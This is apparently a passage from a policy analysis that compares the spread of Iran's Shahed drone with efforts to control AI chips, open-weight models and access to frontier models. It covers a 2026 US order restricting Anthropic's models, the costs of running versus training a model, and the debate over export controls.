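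The order at first made no exception for allied users, including those in Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. The exemption of 26 June restored Mythos to some American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. When the order ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to its international partners, so allied defenders waited longer for Mythos than ordinary customers did for Fable.

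The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a mistake but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost access too, which supports this view. Whatever the motive, foreign hospitals and ministries still have to plan for the next interruption.

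### Do such orders push countries towards Chinese models?

Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin" after the order. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* quotes both him and Emily Weinstein, who compares China's cheap AI to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* says earlier American controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption led buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop substitutes.

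Woodward and Rogoyski draw a parallel with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system despite its alliance with the United States, and so did China. Even a short shutdown gives countries a stronger reason to look for alternatives than the possibility of one.

The Trump administration replies that partners are still choosing American technology. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration on AI as part of Pax Silica, an American-led effort to build a bloc for AI and chip supplies. He called digital sovereignty, the push for home-grown systems, "backward and counterproductive". But signing the declaration doesn't commit a country to buying a particular model, and some partners also want more independence. Omran Sharaf,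 an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios it was too early to know what the order would mean for the spread of American technology.

Relying on Chinese models is also risky, because Beijing could restrict future versions. Kimi K3's results in the British and American tests suggest that a cyber defender who switched to it would get a weaker tool. For translation or routine office work, that difference in capability may matter much less than price and secure access.

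None of these forecasts includes figures on how many customers switched because of the order. The order may have encouraged more customers to keep a second model ready than to leave American suppliers altogether. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly recommend that smaller states negotiate guaranteed access to the leading models and keep open-weight ones as a backup.

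## Where the drone cases match AI and where they differ

Nobody can switch off a drone design, a smuggled chip or a downloaded model the way Anthropic switched off its two models in June 2026. Six practical conditions determine whether governments can control them.

| | Shahed drone | Autonomy software | AI chips | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | many for most parts, few for engines and modems | free code; few makers of the best onboard processors | one to three firms at many steps | several, the strongest in China |
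| Substitutes | good, mostly Chinese | good | weaker Chinese chips, or rented ones | good, some months behind the best closed models |
| Know-how | moderate, and Iran taught it | moderate | very high to make, moderate to use | moderate to run, high to train |
| Useful quantity | thousands a month | one processor per drone | 16 to run a very large model, 10,000 or more to train one | one copy |
| Cost of a copy | about $35,000 to $70,000 | almost nothing, plus a processor | about $30,000, more if smuggled | almost nothing, plus chips to run it |
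| Third-country supply | Iran sold the design, China sells parts | Chinese firms sell ready-made cameras | resellers, mainly in Asia | Chinese firms publish the weights |

On most of these points, autonomy software and open-weight models are even harder to control than the drone. AI chips are easier to control, but mainly when the buyer needs thousands of them.

### Suppliers and substitutes

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips with nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 companies worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three. But controls also require a government that can give those companies orders. The few companies that make the turbojets and mesh modems in Russia's newer drones are in China, while the companies that dominate AI chips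 are in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which largely cooperate on controls. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives three more reasons why chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters of chips use so much power that they are hard to hide. A seller can withhold a chip, but anyone with a file can share copies and keep the original. Computing power is easy to measure, so a rule can set a clear limit on it. Drone parts are physical objects too, but no single measurement distinguishes a microcontroller used in a drone from one used in a washing machine.

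Substitutes did much to undermine the controls on the drone. Russia found Chinese engines, antennas and modems, and no public data show that these parts made its drones less reliable. Companies selling AI chips predicted the same outcome when they wanted to send hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, arguing that China would make the same offer if the United States refused. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner rejected this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast, agreeing with the host that China could not make the chips.

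That answer has become less convincing since the Chinese company Meituan trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips in 2026. Still, one broker resold smuggled Nvidia chips for about twice their cost, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if an equally good Chinese chip were easy to get. But part of the mark-up may reflect scarcity, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand for AI chips exceeds supply everywhere.

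### What theories of diffusion get right

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses one of several explanations in political science for why some military technologies spread faster than others. A state needs the money to acquire a technology and armed forces willing to reorganise around it, which he calls adoption capacity. Commercial technology spreads faster because companies profit from selling and imitating it. Reorganisation is hardest when a new weapon threatens a service's main task or its most powerful people. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its navy was so attached to battleships that it mainly used carrier aircraft to spot targets for them. The United States and Japan were quicker to see that carriers could attack on their own.

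The Shahed's spread to Russia fits this theory well. The drone was cheap and contained mostly commercial parts, so even a heavily sanctioned state could afford it. Russia already fired cruise missiles at preset coordinates, and it used the Shahed in much the same way. The main adjustment was accepting heavy drone losses. CSIS (2025) found that Russia often lost more than 75% of its drones, yet increased its launches from about 200 a week in September 2024 to more than 1,000 by March 2025.

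The United States was slower to adopt such drones, despite its long experience with more expensive ones. It evidently found it harder to decide that the Shahed was worth having than to copy it. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon took only eighteen months to field the LUCAS, its drone based on the Shahed, but Ukraine had been recovering Shaheds for more than a year before those eighteen months began. The Pentagon still spends less than 0.5% of its budget on fielding cheap precision weapons of this kind.

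Andrea and Mauro Gilli were more sceptical, concluding in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated. They argued that countries need laboratories, test sites and experience to make advanced weapons, and a supporting organisation and infrastructure to use them. They studied reconnaissance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which can circle over an area before they attack, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

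In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), the Gillis pointed out that most countries had no communications satellites and so could not operate drones much beyond 100 km. Iran avoided that problem with the Shahed, which has no remote pilot and navigates by satellite signals that anyone can receive. The Gillis also expected simple countermeasures to work against drones. Ukraine does stop most Shaheds, but Russia launches so many that hundreds still get through each month.

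The Gillis also noted that Russian drones could hit only fixed targets and that Iran had a history of displaying fake weapons. But the Iranian design worked, and hitting fixed targets such as power stations was enough to make it valuable.

The Gillis' main mistake was to assume that a drone has to perform well to matter. But they were writing about drones good enough to change the global distribution of military power, and the Shahed had not won Russia the war by late 2026. They were also right that know-how matters. Russia paid for 600,000 hours of training, and missing documents still helped to delay production at Alabuga.

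*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) argues that advanced weapons have become so complex that imitators struggle to match them, even with stolen information. It examines the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and China's attempts to copy American stealth fighters. The Shahed is consistent with this argument because it is simple enough to copy from wreckage.

AI chips are more like stealth fighters than drones, because someone who stole the complete design of an H100 would still need a factory with lithography machines that only ASML makes. A large AI model may be just as complex, but copying its weights doesn't require understanding how they work. The Gillis' argument therefore applies to making chips and training models, but not to copying a finished model.

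Training a new leading model takes rare skills. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) thinks the researchers who matter for it probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Some of their work needs little equipment. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small.

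Many ideas that work in small AI experiments fail in larger models, so a developer without a large cluster may not know which ones to use. Russia could test its ideas at full scale on drones it was going to lose anyway.

### What two servers can do

Horowitz pointed out in 2018 that using a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, and the size of current models makes it possible to put numbers on the difference. At 4 bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs

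2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Two servers with eight chips each therefore have

2 × 8 × 141 = 2,256 gigabytes, or about 2.3 terabytes.

The weights would need two servers, which would have about 850 gigabytes left for the text the model is processing. At roughly $250,000 each, the servers would cost about half a million dollars.

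Storing the parameters at 4 bits makes a model somewhat less accurate. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites a test in which a small Llama 3 model got only about 0.02% worse at predicting text when its parameters went from 16 bits to 8. Going down to 4 bits removes more information, and how much this reduces accuracy depends on the model. Servers with enough memory to hold a model may still run it slowly. Two servers might be enough for a research group or a team of hackers, but not for millions of customers.

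Training such a model on the same 16 chips would be impractical. The 2025 US rule on model weights uses a figure of 10²⁶ operations, which can serve as a proxy for a large training run. An H200 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the same as an H100, so 16 of them would need a century. Even GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figure, which would take the 16 chips 20 years. Training also requires several times as much memory as running a model, because the chips must also store how each parameter is changing.

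| H200 chips | Copies of the model they can run | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 100 years |
| 1,000 | 62 | 19 months |
| 10,000 | 625 | 58 days |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 6 days |

The times assume every chip runs at top speed. Real training runs take considerably longer, so the gap between using and training a model is even wider than the table shows.

A thousand chips would be about 0.15% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought to China by the end of 2025. They would hardly matter to a Chinese training programme, but in Iran they could run about 60 copies of one of the world's strongest open-weight models, each handling several requests at once.

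The largest developers work on a different scale. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, about 76,000 times the cost of the two servers. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Export controls could keep a sanctioned state from competing at that scale even if they failed to stop it from getting a few hundred servers.

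Iran had to learn to make its own copies of the Limbach engine because every Shahed launched uses one up, whereas a state with 16 AI chips can keep using them without learning to make more.

### How long a fixed threshold stays useful

The missile regime's 500 kg payload threshold still covers the nuclear-capable missiles it was meant for. An AI threshold can become outdated much faster, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power.

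In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen about 47-fold. Earlier estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and annual falls of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold for two sets of mathematics problems.

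These rates make it possible to estimate how much time a price increase buys. If controls multiply a buyer's costs by *m*, and the cost of the same performance falls by a factor of *r* each year, the buyer is back at the original cost after

*t* = ln *m* ÷ ln *r* years.

| Annual fall in cost | Delay if controls double the cost | Delay if controls quadruple it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 7 months | 14 months |
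| 13-fold | 3 months | 6 months |
| 24.5-fold | 3 months | 5 months |

Paying four times the usual price, as Russia did to Chinese suppliers in 2025, would set a model's user back only about six months at Epoch AI's average rate.

Russia, by contrast, has to pay any mark-up on the engine, the anti-jamming antenna and the electronics again for every drone it builds. UNITED24 Media's *The World Is Just Discovering Drone Warfare* quotes Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, as saying that those parts account for about half of the $40,000 to $45,000 cost of a Russian-built drone.

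The calculation for AI has two limits. Epoch AI measured the cost of using models, and the cost of training them may fall at a different rate. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce costs without reducing the number of chips a buyer needs. The threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access is about 760 H100s. A job that now takes 7,600 would fit under it in about 11 months if the entire 13-fold yearly fall came from more efficient models, or in just over two years if efficiency improved only threefold a year.

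Some capable models already run on hardware that no data-centre rule covers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several tests of general ability. The lag may be longer for hacking or other specialised skills.

Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A government that wants to know who is training the strongest models can raise its threshold as models grow. But a government that wants to keep a particular ability, such as hacking a power grid, out of everyone's hands would have to keep lowering its threshold. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few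 enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

### Whether a third country would supply

Russia got its drone design from Iran and many of the parts from China. Chivvis and Keating (2024), in *Cooperation Between China, Iran, North Korea, and Russia*, warn against seeing these countries as a bloc. They found that almost all the cooperation was between pairs of countries and that it mostly served Russia's war in Ukraine, so it might not outlast the war. They consider China the group's central member. Thousands of North Koreans have since reportedly arrived at Russian drone factories, which suggests that at least one of these relationships has deepened.

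Chivvis and Keating also found that Russia and Iran had not shared their offensive hacking tools, partly because each feared the other might one day use them against it. The same fear could stop a government from handing over an AI model with exceptional hacking ability. But Moonshot published Kimi K3 for everyone, so nobody in Beijing had to decide whether Iran should have it, and mistrust between governments did not limit access.

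Chips are different because a supplier has to give them up. China is short of advanced chips, so its own developers lose every one it sends to Iran. Sanctioned states are therefore more likely to get chips from profit-seeking resellers than from a friendly government, though they need so few that even a handful of resellers is enough.

### The dispute over controls

Gupta, Walker and Reddie call export controls on AI hardware futile. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on Nvidia's H20 chip. Tencent split the model into specialised parts so that it would not need all of them for each word, stored numbers less precisely, and spread the work efficiently over many chips. Gupta and colleagues expect Nvidia and its Chinese customers to get around each new limit in the same way. Russia has similarly used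 substitute parts to keep its drones in production.

But Tencent was using an American chip that it could buy legally, so its success shows only that the US limit was generous. A stricter limit might still have worked. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three-quarters of an H100's, but on the measure in the US rules it is only about 15%, which means Tencent would have needed more than six H20s to do the work of one H100. American developers can also use the same techniques on better chips, so greater efficiency does not by itself close the gap.

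Three prominent supporters of controls take almost the opposite view. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, want to stop dangerous AI from spreading to terrorists and other malicious actors. Toner summarises their proposal as tracking chips to limit their spread, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models. Tracking chips is more realistic than similar controls on drone engines because AI chips have few suppliers. The measures also reinforce one another, because someone who cannot obtain a model's weights has to train a model, which takes a large cluster of chips.

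That protection disappears if a developer publishes the weights. Toner considers chip controls useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further, arguing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They say a strict regime would have to restrict open-weight models and even internet access to closed ones, and that one breakthrough in cheaper training could undermine it. Their claim about bottlenecks holds for running a published model but not for training the largest ones. The Hendrycks proposal would need China's cooperation to keep published models from spreading.

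Toner prefers to use controls to gain time. Like AISI, she sees the gap between the best models and widely available ones as time to prepare, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use that time to help power companies secure their systems, for example, or to screen orders for synthetic DNA. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also calls for societies to reduce the harm a given AI capability would do once it has spread. Neither proposal requires governments to keep a model secret for ever.

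The drone history shows how easily governments can waste such a period. Observers had known about the Shahed-136 for two years before Russia began launching it at Ukraine. By the time the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, Ukraine had spent more than three years shooting Shaheds down. Yet Horowitz and Kahn write that less than two days into the war, American media reported possible interceptor shortages, and that the US asked Ukraine for help.

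Ukraine, which was under attack, adapted much faster and at one point stopped more than 95% of propeller-driven drones. An adaptation buffer of four to eight months would therefore help most where somebody has already planned and paid for the work. Kapoor and Narayanan also favour such preparation but acknowledge that the US government has done little of it. Toner doesn't promise that preparation will succeed, particularly if AI advances very quickly.

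Belfield instead uses nuclear energy as a precedent. An international agency would inspect large AI developers, and only countries that followed its rules could import the most advanced chips. Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine because it can become part of many weapons and civilian products. On either view, a cheap drone is a poor guide to the most advanced AI. That objection is reasonable for training, since nothing in the Shahed's supply chain resembles TSMC or ASML.

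The nuclear model is much less convincing for a sanctioned state that downloads an AI model and runs it on a few smuggled servers, or puts recognition software in a drone. Sastry and colleagues strongly favour using chips to govern AI, but say that small specialised systems, including military ones, probably need other measures. Belfield also accepts that the nuclear model would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.
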